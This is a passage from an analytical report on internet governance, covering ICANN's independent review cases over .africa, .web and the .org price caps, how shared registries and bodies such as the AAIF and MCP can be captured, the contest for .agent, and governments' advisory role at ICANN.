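**.africa.** DotConnectAfrica (DCA), a non-profit trust, applied for .africa in March 2012. ZA Central Registry (ZACR), a South African company with the African Union's support, also applied. The GAC advised ICANN to reject DCA's application, and a board committee did so in June 2013. DCA filed for review that October.

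ICANN refused to wait for the result because it considered DCA's case "exceedingly weak". According to DCA's submissions, ICANN signed a contract with ZACR on 24 March 2014, a day after DCA asked it not to. DCA requested emergency relief on 28 March, and on 12 May the panel told ICANN to stop processing any application for .africa.

In the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* of July 2015, the panel's three arbitrators found that the board had broken the bylaws, because it should at least have investigated before accepting the governments' objection. They recommended that ICANN keep .africa out of the root and let DCA's application continue. They did not recommend giving DCA the 18 months or more it had requested to collect the government support it lacked.

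A week later ICANN (2015) agreed to resume its evaluation of DCA's application. It also repaid DCA $198,046.04 in costs. But DCA still needed the support of African governments, and ZACR eventually got the domain.

Seven companies applied for .web, and Nu Dotco won the auction in July 2016 with a bid of $135 million. Verisign then disclosed that it had provided the money in return for Nu Dotco's promise to transfer the .web contract to it later. Afilias, the second-highest bidder, argued that this broke the auction rules and filed for review in November 2018.

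ICANN's *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022) quotes the main findings of the panel's May 2021 ruling. The panel found that ICANN's staff had moved towards a contract with Nu Dotco without deciding whether Nu Dotco's deal with Verisign was allowed, and that the board had not stopped them. ICANN had also failed to tell Afilias that the board would not consider its complaints while other proceedings were under way. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or give .web to Afilias. It reasoned that ICANN had the expertise to judge the deal and should do so first.

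Afilias asked the panel to interpret and correct its ruling. In December 2021 the panel called the request "frivolous" and ordered Afilias to pay ICANN's legal fees of $236,884.39 for that stage. ICANN then took 16 months to decide about the deal, according to Domain Incite, and let Nu Dotco's bid stand. Altanovo, which had taken over Afilias's application, filed a second case in July 2023 and withdrew it in July 2026, ten years after the auction.

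The registrar Namecheap challenged ICANN's decision to remove the price caps on .org and .info. Registries charge registrars for each name, so Namecheap could show that it had a direct interest. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had violated its articles and bylaws. CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023) reported that this made the decision invalid. But the board treated the panel's recommendations as non-binding, had an economist study the market, and did not restore the caps. ICANN's *Briefing Materials 1* (2024) quotes the economist's view that price controls suit only firms with "substantial and durable market power", which .org and .info did not have.

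In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, DCA's founder, Sophia Bekele, lists .registry and .persiangulf among the claimants who won or waited but gained nothing. The label .registry is misleading because the claimant was a company called Dot Registry, which wanted .inc, .llc and .llp. It won in July 2016. By Bekele's account, ICANN had to pay it $235,000 in fees, but it did not get any of the three domains.

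Bekele says that the .persiangulf case ended in January 2026, after eleven years and more than $274,000 in panel fees, when people noticed that the claimant company had been dissolved in Bahrain in 2018. This account may combine two cases. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of Arab states, brought the .persiangulf complaint to keep that name out of the root, while a Bahraini company, GCCIX, brought a separate complaint over .gcc. Because the Council wanted to block a domain, its case is also a poor example of a claimant who was denied one.

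The three cases with the fullest public figures show how long and how expensive a review can be.

| Case | Filed | Main ruling | Time taken | Arbitrators and administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | 20 months | $408,067 |
| .web (first case) | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 months | $1,198,493 |
| Namecheap | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 months | $855,731 |

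The bylaws set a target of six months from the panel's formation to a decision. In the second .web case, forming the panel took eight months and reaching a hearing took another twenty.

The table leaves out legal fees, which the parties rarely disclose. Bekele puts them in the millions of dollars. She has reason to stress the expense, but her figure is plausible given the .web case, where the panel awarded Afilias a reduced amount of $450,000 for its lawyers' work on a single preliminary request.

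### Winning without a remedy

Bekele complains in *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* (CircleID, September 2026) that ICANN offers plenty of procedures but no reliable way for claimants to get back what they lost. She writes that "Process cannot become the remedy for the failure of process," and presents the article as a warning to companies in the new application round.

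DCA sued after its review, and by Bekele's account ICANN argued in court that DCA should have sought another review instead. The court stopped the claim because DCA's lawyers had told the review panel that the company had no other forum. Afilias's successor went back to a panel but still did not get .web. Bekele concludes that claimants are sent from one route to another until they give up.

The panels' rulings support her on the main point. In .africa and .web, the arbitrators found that ICANN had committed serious breaches, then returned the decision to ICANN. The .africa panel had already warned in 2014 that if its rulings were merely advisory, applicants might win after an expensive process, only for ICANN to ignore the result. It also noted that ICANN required applicants to give up their right to sue.

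Some of Bekele's other claims go further than the rulings. She alleges misconduct by ICANN's staff over .africa, including help with the African Union's letter of support for ZACR. The .africa panel said it did not need to settle DCA's other criticisms. Murphy (2015) reports that ICANN acknowledged drafting a letter for the African Union and said it would have done the same for DCA if DCA had had any government support. A different ruling would not necessarily have given DCA the domain, because DCA lacked the support that the rules required.

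The delay also hurt the other side. The African Union Commission complained in August 2015 that ICANN's "dysfunctional accountability process" had held up .africa for years.

Defenders of the reforms think critics expect the wrong thing from them. Drazek and colleagues argue that complaints usually come from parties whose narrow interests clashed with someone else's, and that the system is meant to keep ICANN within its bylaws. Verisign makes a similar point about .web, saying Afilias asked for far more than the bylaws allow a panel to grant. Both have a stake, since Verisign paid for the winning bid and Drazek worked there. Still, a panel that gave .web to Afilias would have taken it from a company that had bid $135 million, and the arbitrators would have had to judge the auction themselves. Only one applicant can have a given domain, so it is hard to compensate one without harming another.

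Rulings can also change what ICANN does in later disputes. The .africa decision established that the board must think for itself about governments' advice, and a 2017 panel applied the same principle to .amazon.

The dispute between Bekele and the defenders therefore depends on what a review is for. If its purpose is to make ICANN follow its rules in future, the record is fairly good. But a company that has spent years and millions of dollars on an application reasonably wants more. The panels could have partly served both aims by setting a deadline for ICANN's new decision. In the .web case, this might have saved much of the 16 months.

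Applicants in the 2026 round have a stronger process than DCA had. The 2016 reforms extended review to the actions of ICANN's staff as well as its board, and made the panel's findings binding. In September 2024 ICANN also named the first twelve members of a standing panel, from which parties are expected to choose their arbitrators, according to the ICDR's *IRP Standing Panel*. The .africa panel had complained ten years earlier that there was no standing panel. But the .web and Namecheap cases began after the 2016 reforms, and neither claimant got the outcome it wanted. A successful challenge by one of the ten companies that applied for .agent would probably lead to another decision by ICANN.

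### A company struck off by mistake

Suppose Larkspur, a small travel company, has thirty agents that book hotels and bring in $2,000 a day. Hotels accept only agents listed in a shared registry. At 9:00 on Monday, the registry's staff act on a false complaint and revoke all thirty registrations. The public status list shows the change by 9:05, and hotels start turning Larkspur's agents away.

If the registry copied ICANN's remedies, Larkspur would have four options. At ICANN's speed, these could take as long as they did for DCA. ICANN's board took 43 days to reject DCA's request for reconsideration, DCA waited 45 days for emergency relief, and DCA's full review took 623 days.

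| Remedy | What it could do for Larkspur | Time | Revenue lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the registry's own board | Put the agents back, if the board admits the mistake | 43 days | $86,000 |
| Emergency arbitrator | Pause the decision | 45 days | $90,000 |
| Full independent review | Find that the registry broke its rules, then return the decision to it | 623 days | $1.2 million |
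| Vote by the user groups | Nothing, since it covers budgets, rules and directors | At least 49 days, plus a forum | Not applicable |

The emergency remedy may be less useful to Larkspur than it was to DCA. DCA needed ICANN to leave things as they were until the panel ruled, so an order to stop was enough. Larkspur has already lost its place on the list, so a freeze would keep it off, and it needs an order to undo the revocation.

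ICANN's delays did less immediate harm because its disputes mostly concerned domains that nobody was using yet. An applicant for .web lost time and opportunity, but Larkspur loses customers from the first day and would probably run out of money before any panel met. It could not afford the lawyers either, since the $450,000 that Afilias recovered for one preliminary request equals 225 days of Larkspur's revenue.

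### What a useful appeal needs

Larkspur first has to know what happened, so at 9:00 the registry should send it the reason for the revocation, the evidence and a way to reply, in a form that both people and software can process. In urgent cases the registry may have to act before hearing the company's side, but it can still send the notice at the same time. If it has to protect the person who complained, it can withhold their name and still identify the transactions in question.

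Next, somebody has to decide within hours whether to restore the agents while the dispute continues. That person should not be the one who revoked them. The decision involves a trade-off between two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the revocation was a mistake, *C* the company's hourly loss while its agents are off the list, and *D* the hourly harm they would do to others if they really were dangerous. Restoring them does less expected harm when

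*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Larkspur loses about $83 an hour. If the chance of a mistake is 50%, the registry should restore its agents only if they could do less than $83 of damage an hour. If the chance is 90%, the limit rises to $750.

The registry can make restoration safer by attaching conditions. For example, hotels could accept Larkspur's agents again but limit their combined spending to $500 an hour. If spending is the main danger, restoration with that limit makes sense once the chance that the original decision was a mistake exceeds about 86%. A spending limit would do little to stop an agent from stealing data, so the registry should be slower to restore one accused of that.

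Allowing appeals against revocation would require a change to the Agent Name Service (ANS), where revocations are final. The authority could suppress an agent first and revoke it only after the time for an appeal has passed. It would still need to revoke immediately when somebody has stolen an agent's keys, and the agent's owner would then want new certificates quickly.

An independent arbitrator should make the final decision and have the power to order reinstatement. Putting Larkspur back on the list takes nothing from anyone else, so the main argument against giving ICANN's panels such a power, that awarding .web to one company takes it from another, does not apply here. The arbitrator also has to decide only whether the evidence justified removing these agents, which is a narrower question than whether a $135 million auction was fair. The registry's rules should set a deadline for complying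 with the order, so that the registry can't begin its own review of a case it has lost.

The registry should appoint the arbitrators before it revokes its first agent. ICANN's slow progress towards a standing panel suggests that an institution has little reason to hurry once it is operating. Several registries could share a pool of arbitrators in different time zones, and this would also make it harder for any one registry to fill the pool with arbitrators who favor it.

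The registry should pay for the arbitrator, as ICANN usually does, but an appeal would be affordable only if Larkspur could also manage without specialist lawyers. One arbitrator could decide most cases within a few days, using written evidence. If a registry lists a million agents, one in a thousand appeals each year, and each appeal costs $500, the total is $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per agent. A small deposit, refunded unless the appeal is frivolous, would discourage owners of malicious agents from appealing to buy time.

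Large disputes about which companies may issue certificates would still need a slower and more thorough hearing. A user body like the Empowered Community could help by blocking a bad rule before it causes thousands of wrongful revocations.

Finally, the correction has to reach the hotels. The registry should publish reinstatements through the same channel as revocations and at the same speed, and require services that use its list to check for both. Even then, a hotel may decide to avoid a company that has been in trouble, and the permanent public log in ANS makes this more likely. If an arbitrator finds that a revocation was wrong, the authority should add an entry that records the finding and links to the original, so that hotels and insurers searching the log later do not mistake the registry's error for misconduct by Larkspur.

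## How a shared registry can be captured

A shared institution is captured when it serves a narrow group instead of everyone who depends on it. This seldom takes bribery. The group may have more votes than anyone else, or it may buy the organisation that runs the registry. A member with enough money can also sue until the registry can no longer act against it. An arbitrator can put Larkspur's agents back on the list if the registry's staff made a mistake, but can't help if the staff correctly applied rules that favour Larkspur's largest competitor.

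### The end of the .org price caps

Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, charges registrars a yearly fee for each name. Until 2019, its contract with ICANN capped increases in that fee at 10% a year. When the contract came up for renewal, ICANN proposed to drop the cap and move .org onto the standard terms it uses for newer domains. More than 3,000 people and organisations sent comments, nearly all of them opposed. ICANN signed the new contract without the cap at the end of June 2019. An independent panel later found in the Namecheap case that ICANN had broken its own rules, but the cap did not come back.

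ICANN had several reasons for lifting the .org price cap. More than a thousand other top-level domains already had no cap, owners could renew a .org name for up to ten years at the old price before a rise took effect, and ICANN expected competition from other domains to hold prices down. But competition protects someone choosing their first domain name much more than it protects a charity that has printed the same .org address on its leaflets for twenty years. If the charity moved, its supporters would keep going to the old address, which someone else might have bought.

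This could happen without anyone behaving badly. ICANN negotiates a contract with the registry, and the people who pay for the names can only comment on the draft. A one-dollar rise costs the owner of one name a dollar a year, so the owner has little reason to comment. Across roughly ten million .org names, it brings PIR about $10 million a year, which justifies hiring lawyers. ICANN had little to gain, because it collects a fixed fee per name and no share of the price. The case is better evidence that owners had no part in the negotiation than that ICANN was favouring the registries.

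### Half the votes on a root server council

The organisations that run the root servers may soon get a governing body in which they hold half the votes. At present nobody can remove an operator or appoint a new one. A working group of operators and people from ICANN's constituent groups spent six years on a plan to change this and agreed on it by consensus on 18 February 2026, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*.

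The plan would create a council with 24 votes. Each of the twelve operators would have one, registries for generic domains would choose six members, and managers of country domains would choose the other six. The IETF, IANA and Verisign, as root zone maintainer, would attend without a vote. ICANN would pay for most of the new structure in the first two of three phases.

If the council decided by simple majority, the operators could block any proposal by voting together, and they would need only one more vote to pass their own. That vote could come from Verisign, which runs two root servers as well as .com, if the generic registries chose one of its employees. US government bodies would hold three of the operators' votes.

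The Internet Architecture Board sent its objections to ICANN's board on 15 October. It argued that the plan could not hold the operators to account, yet promised them permanent funding and, in practice, a guaranteed place. It asked for six changes before anyone sets up the council:

- Ordinary users, governments, the address registries, the IETF and the Architecture Board itself should join the council.
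- Operators, domain registries and these other groups should have equal weight.
- An organisation that runs both a root server and a top-level domain should not vote twice.
- An independent body should hear appeals about the appointment, suspension or removal of an operator.
- The community should have the same kind of control over the council that it has over ICANN's board.
- ICANN should settle the funding before the council exists.

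The Architecture Board also complained that the working group had put off many objections from a 2025 consultation to later phases.

The operators have arguments for holding half the votes. The plan builds on a 2018 proposal by their own advisory committee at ICANN, under which operators should stay independent of each other and of any single authority. They built the service and have largely paid for it themselves, so they might ignore a council that regularly outvoted them. Their independence also makes the root hard to censor, which is a reason to forbid the council from telling operators what to serve, but not a reason to give them half the votes when one of them has performed badly. If the three blocs had equal weight, the operators would still have a third of the votes.

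The Architecture Board has an interest too, since it is asking for a seat. The stakes are also smaller than they look from the vote count, because the operators would gain money and secure tenure but no say over the root zone's contents. ICANN's board was due to discuss the plan at its October workshop, with no decision scheduled.

### The attempt to buy .org

In November 2019, less than five months after the price cap ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society is a non-profit that promotes an open internet and supports the IETF. It had controlled .org since 2003, and most of its income came from selling .org names. Its leaders wanted an endowment that did not depend on a single product. The sale would have made PIR a for-profit company.

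The sale failed because the registry contract required ICANN's consent before control of PIR could change, and ICANN withheld it. Dyson, who joined the campaign against the sale, remembers it as an attempt by ICANN to sell the registry, but ICANN was not the seller.

Charities and digital rights groups feared higher prices, and feared that an owner who answered to investors might suspend the names of controversial groups to please a government or a large company. Ethos offered to set up a council with a veto over some policies, and to keep price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the price more than double. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising Ethos, and the sale followed so soon after the end of the price cap that many people suspected a connection, though nobody proved one.

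In April 2020 the attorney general of California, who supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN, urged ICANN's board to reject the deal. The board did so on 30 April. It objected to replacing an owner that had a public mission with one that served investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the deal would have placed on PIR.

Drazek and colleagues credit the Empowered Community's unused powers with some influence over this refusal. The attorney general's letter is at least as good an explanation, because it arrived 15 days before the vote and came from an official who could take ICANN to court. Either way, the board could refuse only because the contract gave it the right to. Agent registries can change hands as easily as PIR nearly did. For example, GoDaddy could sell the registry it runs for the Agent Name Service, and its customers could object only if their contracts let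 them.

### AFRINIC in court

AFRINIC, based in Mauritius, distributes internet addresses in Africa. The supply of older IPv4 addresses has largely run out elsewhere, so buyers pay tens of dollars for each one. In 2019 a researcher and a South African news site exposed the theft of millions of addresses from AFRINIC's records, apparently with inside help. The registry then began to check how its members were using their addresses.

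Cloud Innovation, a company run by Lu Heng, who later wrote *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, held more than six million IP addresses from AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry. In 2021 AFRINIC moved to end the company's membership, arguing that Cloud Innovation was not using the addresses as it had said it would and was using many of them outside Africa. Cloud Innovation replied that AFRINIC had no right to dictate where anyone used an address, and went to court in Mauritius. Even at $20 each, six million addresses are worth $120 million, many times AFRINIC's annual income.

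In July 2021 a judge froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, and the other regional registries offered emergency money. Dozens of cases followed. Court orders held up board elections, and by 2022 the board had too few directors to make decisions. AFRINIC also lost its chief executive. In 2023 a court put the registry under a receiver. The receiver stopped an election in June 2025 over a disputed power of attorney, and ICANN protested. AFRINIC's members elected a board that September. By then Cloud Innovation had asked the courts to wind AFRINIC up.

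Addresses that AFRINIC had already handed out kept working throughout, much as domain names keep working during a short outage at the root. But without a board, the registry could not adopt new policies or a normal budget.

Cloud Innovation didn't take over AFRINIC, so this is capture only in the loose sense that one member's dispute determined what the registry could do for everyone else. The lawsuits are also partly defensible, because AFRINIC wanted to withdraw very valuable addresses, and a registry that could revoke addresses without court review would be dangerous. The courts gave Cloud Innovation a quick and effective remedy, which ICANN's review panels never gave DotConnectAfrica. But only a rich member can use this remedy, and Larkspur could not have kept up one such case, let alone dozens.

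The address system had no way to replace a failing registry. ICANN's 2001 policy explained how to recognise a new regional registry but gave little guidance on what to do if one stopped functioning. In 2025, four years after the accounts were frozen, the address community published draft rules to fill this gap. An agent registry could name a standby operator before it opens and write rules that let a caretaker board act if a court blocks an election.

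### Who holds the seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

The charter of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives its founding companies control from the start, so they did not need to buy or sue anyone to get it. In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues compared that charter with those of two other funds inside the Linux Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF looks after widely used software for running programs in data centres, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a toolkit for building AI models.

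The AAIF now oversees six projects, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and, since August, Google's Agent2Agent. Its members pay fees in four tiers. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the same eight companies have held those places since the AAIF launched in December 2025: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects. The gold members share one seat, so the platinum members hold eight of the nine seats. The platinum members also appoint the entire technical committee.

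| Tier | AAIF board | CNCF board | PyTorch Foundation board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each, at most eight members | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | One seat in total | One per five members, at most three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, at most three | One per ten members, at most three |
| Others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies and two elected contributors | One associate member and one from the technical council |

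Companies normally pay for influence in these funds. The AAIF is the only one of the three with a cap, so a ninth company cannot buy a board seat of its own there unless one of the eight leaves or the charter changes. The cap also prevents a company from packing the board by encouraging its allies to join.

During a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new policies, new projects and an increase in the cap. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. If the period runs from the launch, the vetoes last until the end of 2028.

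MCP also has its own hierarchy under the AAIF. Anyone can contribute, and good contributors can become maintainers. Six core maintainers, who join by invitation, rank above the maintainers and decide technical questions. Two lead maintainers have "ultimate authority over MCP's direction and governance". The leads hold their posts for life, nobody can remove them, and only they may propose changes to MCP's governance. All eight leaders work for the AAIF's platinum members. One lead maintainer also chairs the AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer is its co-chair, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

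Open-source programmers call this common arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life". PyTorch has one too, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove the lead. Active contributors to Kubernetes, the best-known CNCF project, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leads could steer the protocol towards their employers' products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or turn down a security measure that their employers dislike, though they do not accuse anyone at MCP of abusing this power. The AAIF has no policy on conflicts of interest that would make such a decision easier to challenge. The CNCF's charter lists neutrality among its values, and the CNCF has a separate body for companies that use its software without selling it. The AAIF has no such body for companies that rely on MCP, such as banks or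 hotel chains.

The Agent Name Service's protection against capture will depend on the charter it adopts. Its new home is the Linux Foundation. In the foundation's announcement, Ken Huang, lead author of the original paper on the service, said the foundation's model ensures that "no single actor can compromise the integrity of agent discovery". But the foundation also hosts the AAIF, the CNCF and PyTorch, whose charters spread power very differently from one another.

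### How the IETF picks its leaders

The IETF has no members, so nobody can buy a seat. Anyone may join a working group. The group's chairs decide when it has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum, and must make sure that the group has dealt with objections.

A nominating committee fills the IETF's senior posts. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers who have taken part recently, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. The committee serves for a year and appoints people to the Internet Architecture Board, the steering group that approves standards, and the board of the company that handles the IETF's money. Most of these leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same way, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

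A company that wants its own person on the IETF's steering group cannot know whether any of its staff will be drawn for the committee that chooses the group's members, and IETF rules allow no more than two people from one employer on that committee. The random draw gives less protection against capture by a whole industry. If eight in ten volunteers worked for technology companies, about eight of the ten people drawn would too.

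The IETF is less open in practice than its rules imply. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis of the years 2010 to 2019, in which the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards. Technology companies pay people to work on standards full time, although the IETF treats all participants as individuals. Other critics say a confrontational style drives away non-profit groups. Some of the concentration in authorship is harmless, since people who do more work write more documents. Still, the IETF's defenders cannot claim it represents the billions of people who use its standards.

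Large companies therefore have a lot of influence in both places. But IETF participants can wait for a bad leader's term to end or start a recall, while MCP participants can complain or leave. Leaving is hard because most of the companies that might fund a rival protocol already support MCP through the AAIF.

### The case for a few people in charge

Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers 15 months after the protocol's release, while the internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers. A small group can keep a design consistent while it grows that fast, whereas a large committee might add every member's favourite feature. A small group may also be better at security, because somebody has to impose changes that inconvenience nearly everyone, and two people with final authority can do so sooner than an assembly.

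Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentration may help security and may even be necessary for it. The record so far only modestly supports this argument. When OX Security reported the flaw in MCP's official kits, Anthropic left it to application makers to guard against it. That may have been the right decision, but in this case concentrated authority did not produce the difficult change that its defenders expect of it.

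The history of the internet's own protocols also gives some support to both sides. In the 1980s governments and large vendors backed a rival set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which national delegations negotiated over many years. The delegations had to reconcile so many interests that the specifications became too complex to implement reliably. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP, the protocols they were trying to replace. This is a reason for caution about running MCP through national delegations. But the TCP/IP community was also open to newcomers, and it kept its pace without leaders in lifetime posts by asking for working software before it approved a standard.

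The founders' vetoes expire, but nothing else in either set of rules has an end date. This weakens another defence, that the concentration of power is temporary and will ease when growth slows. At MCP, the only people who can propose reducing it are the two who would lose power. Adopting PyTorch's removal rule would be a modest first step, since a lead maintainer who keeps the confidence of the core maintainers would lose nothing.

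### Thirteen bids for .agent

Some of the same companies have applied for .agent, the most obvious domain for AI agents. ICANN's list of new applications, published on 7 October 2026, shows 13 applicants for it, three more than Coleman counted, and no other name drew more. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* names OpenAI, Meta and Charleston Road Registry, Google's registry arm, among them. According to CircleID's *From Apps to Agents*, the others include the domain companies Radix, XYZ and Intercap; a subsidiary of Identity Digital; an applicant that gives Alibaba Cloud as its website; and a community applicant called Open Agent Registry.

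Several of these bidders already have a role elsewhere in agent infrastructure. OpenAI and Google sit on the AAIF's board and have also applied for .mcp, the name of the protocol the board oversees. Identity Digital developed DNSid. Anthropic, which created MCP, applied only for .anthropic and .claude.

Balazs Nemethi, who leads the community bid, told Dyson that a commercial winner would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". That overstates the case as long as a .com name serves an agent just as well. But Agent Community, the group behind the bid, wants people to trust .agent at a glance for AI, as they trust .edu for education. Who holds the registry will matter more if that trust grows.

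### How ICANN chooses one winner

In the 2012 round, rival applicants could settle among themselves, and some held private auctions. ICANN's *Module 5 Contention Set Resolution* now forbids such settlements. Since 7 October, applicants for the same name may not discuss their bids with each other, offer money for a withdrawal or agree to transfer the domain after an auction. A breach can lead to disqualification and financial penalties.

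The .web dispute shows why ICANN tightened its rules, but they would not clearly cover a similar deal. The rules ban talks between competing applicants, and Verisign, which paid for the winning bid, was not an applicant for .web. ICANN would have to rely on another rule, such as its requirement that applicants intend in good faith to run the domain themselves.

Applicants could avoid a contest by naming a replacement when they applied and switching to it within 14 days of publication, provided nobody else had chosen the same name. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that 152 applications switched and nine applicants withdrew, so the number still competing for .agent may be below 13. Until 16 March 2027, governments can issue early warnings and others can file formal objections, for instance on behalf of a community that a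 bid would harm.

An applicant that claims to represent a community can then ask for Community Priority Evaluation, in which an outside panel scores the bid. A bid that scores at least 12 of 16 points defeats every ordinary applicant without an auction. If two community bids pass, they go to auction against each other. If none does, ICANN auctions the domain among the remaining applicants.

ICANN's *CPE Vendor Evaluation Guide* (2026) divides the points as follows:

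| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The community exists, is organised and is likely to last | 6 |
| The name fits the community | 4 |
| The registration rules suit the community's purpose | 2 |
| Recognised institutions support the bid and no substantial opposition exists | 4 |

Nemethi's *Why .agent has to be a community bid* counts about 38 applicants that asked for the evaluation in 2012, when the threshold was 14. Five passed, with .osaka and .hotel scoring 15 and .radio, .eco and .spa scoring 14. The bids for .gay and .music each scored 10, so they would have failed under the new threshold too. A commercial company won .gay. DotMusic lost the evaluation but got .music at a private auction, and runs it without community rules in its contract. The new rules ban such private deals.

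ICANN expects to spend 60 to 90 days checking a community bid's proposed commitments and then about 180 days evaluating the bid. If the checks began when objections close in March 2027, the evaluation would end in November or December, not counting any challenge to the result. The winner of .hotel faced several independent reviews.

### What the community bid proposes

The community bid is one of the 13. ICANN lists it under Open Agent Registry, Inc., rather than the Agent Community Foundation, according to Agent Community's *Governance*. The company runs the infrastructure and keeps the membership register. The Foundation, a separate Delaware non-profit, would set the policy on who may have a .agent name and which names to reserve. Dyson now chairs the Foundation's board, which also includes Nemethi and Elliot Noss. Noss helped design one of the lighter identity schemes.

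Agent Community's *One-pager* (2026) describes three things that a visitor could check about a .agent name:

- which person or organisation is responsible for the agent
- which domain and address the agent uses
- whether its operator is in good standing under the community's rules.

The third item takes the registry into judging conduct, at least to some degree.

Nemethi (2026), in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, says that accountability could be public while the owner's identity stayed private until someone needed it. The applicants have proposed their registration rules and governance commitments as contract terms. If ICANN accepts them, its compliance staff could enforce them, and they would still apply if another company took over the registry. This would fix part of what went wrong with .org, where the buyer could offer only new promises of its own.

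The bid's chances depend on whether the panel believes the community is genuine. Agent Community reported 29,514 registered members in June 2026, including 8,231 organisations, and more than 16,000 signed endorsements, including from Hugging Face, Replit and Brave. Those are large numbers for a group that began in January 2025. But membership is free, and members can register interest in names they would like. The group had 98,501 such records, an average of more than three per member, so some people may have joined mainly to get a good name.

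In its rules, ICANN warns the panel against a community "construed merely to get a highly desired generic word". Nemethi insists that Agent Community was not started to get .agent and would continue without it. But in February 2025, less than two months after it began, he wrote, "Everything we do from here is scorecard prep." A sceptical panel could also point out that estate agents and travel agents have an older claim to the word, and that people who build AI agents have many other organisations. Agent Community calls its company the community's "single organizing body", which is close to the wording that earns full marks for organisation.

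A bid can lose four points and still win. If the panel took off one point for organisation, one for the group's short history and two for the fit of the name, the bid would score 12, the minimum needed to win. A serious objection from one established institution could then send it to auction. Dyson had listed Alibaba Cloud among the bid's supporters before an applicant with that company's website entered the contest.

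Agent Community acknowledges the objection that its applicant is also a company, and replies that the real test is whether anyone can take the keys away. Its main answer is the separate Foundation, but the two are not fully separate, because Nemethi submitted the application and sits on the Foundation's board. In July, Agent Community said all five of its discussion groups, including the one on governance, had public archives. According to its current governance page, people must ask to join the governance group, which has no public archive.

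If the bid fails, the domain goes to auction. Dyson says the Foundation lacks the money to win one, and its competitors would include OpenAI, Meta and Google.

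## What governments can demand of the root's manager

The highest bidder wins an auction for a domain, but governments can influence who gets one in other ways. Together they can advise ICANN's board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). A government can also use its laws against an organisation on its territory, which gives the United States much more leverage than other countries because ICANN is in California.

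### How governments advise the board

The GAC is open to every national government. It can also invite treaty organisations and what ICANN calls "distinct economies", a term that avoids the question of whether a place is a state. Each member appoints one representative, who must hold an official post. Sally Costerton, then ICANN's interim chief executive, counted 182 members and 38 observer organisations in an article for the G7's 2024 summit volume.

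Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee has no authority to act for ICANN, and its liaison to the board has no vote. But ICANN must ask for the committee's opinion on any policy that raises public policy concerns, and the board must explain any decision that goes against the committee's advice.

Advice carries more weight when the committee adopts it by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The board can reject consensus advice only if at least 60% of its members vote to do so. It must then try in good faith to find a solution that both sides can accept. If they can't find one, the board can still reject the advice, but it has to publish its reasons.

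The 60% rule is a small obstacle because ten of ICANN's sixteen voting directors can reject consensus advice, only one more than the nine needed to adopt a policy. ICANN had proposed a two-thirds threshold in 2014, and CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) objected that this would amount to a "governmental veto". The people who planned the 2016 handover settled on 60% and limited the special treatment to consensus advice. They feared that the committee might otherwise switch to majority voting, letting a large bloc of states force the board to negotiate. Under their proposal, set out in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the board gained no new duty to carry out the advice.

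Requiring consensus also lets any one government block a proposal. If each of 180 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the committee would agree only about 16% of the time (0.99¹⁸⁰). Agreement is more common than that because governments usually stay silent on subjects that don't concern them. But a company that wants to avoid consensus advice needs only one friendly government to object.

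Since 2016 the GAC has also been one of the five groups in the Empowered Community, which can block some board decisions. Governments could therefore have advised the board to do something and then voted to protect the result. To prevent this, the bylaws remove the GAC's vote when the community challenges a decision the board based on the GAC's consensus advice. A challenge that normally needs support from four of the five groups then needs only three of the remaining four, as long as no more than one objects. The GAC can still give its opinion.

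A weakness of this exclusion is that it applies only if the board has declared the advice a material factor in its decision. The board therefore has some control over whether governments can vote on a challenge to its conduct.

### Eight years for .amazon

The American retailer Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents in April 2012. That November, Brazil and Peru issued an early warning, a notice that a government has concerns about an application. They argued that a company's control of the name would keep people from using it to protect and promote the Amazon region. The name also matched part of the title of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, which eight states in the region had formed, and those states had not supported the bid.

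ICANN's rules gave them little help. Applicants needed a government's support only for names on certain official geographic lists, and "Amazon" was not on them. The application for .amazon passed ICANN's evaluation with 41 points out of 41.

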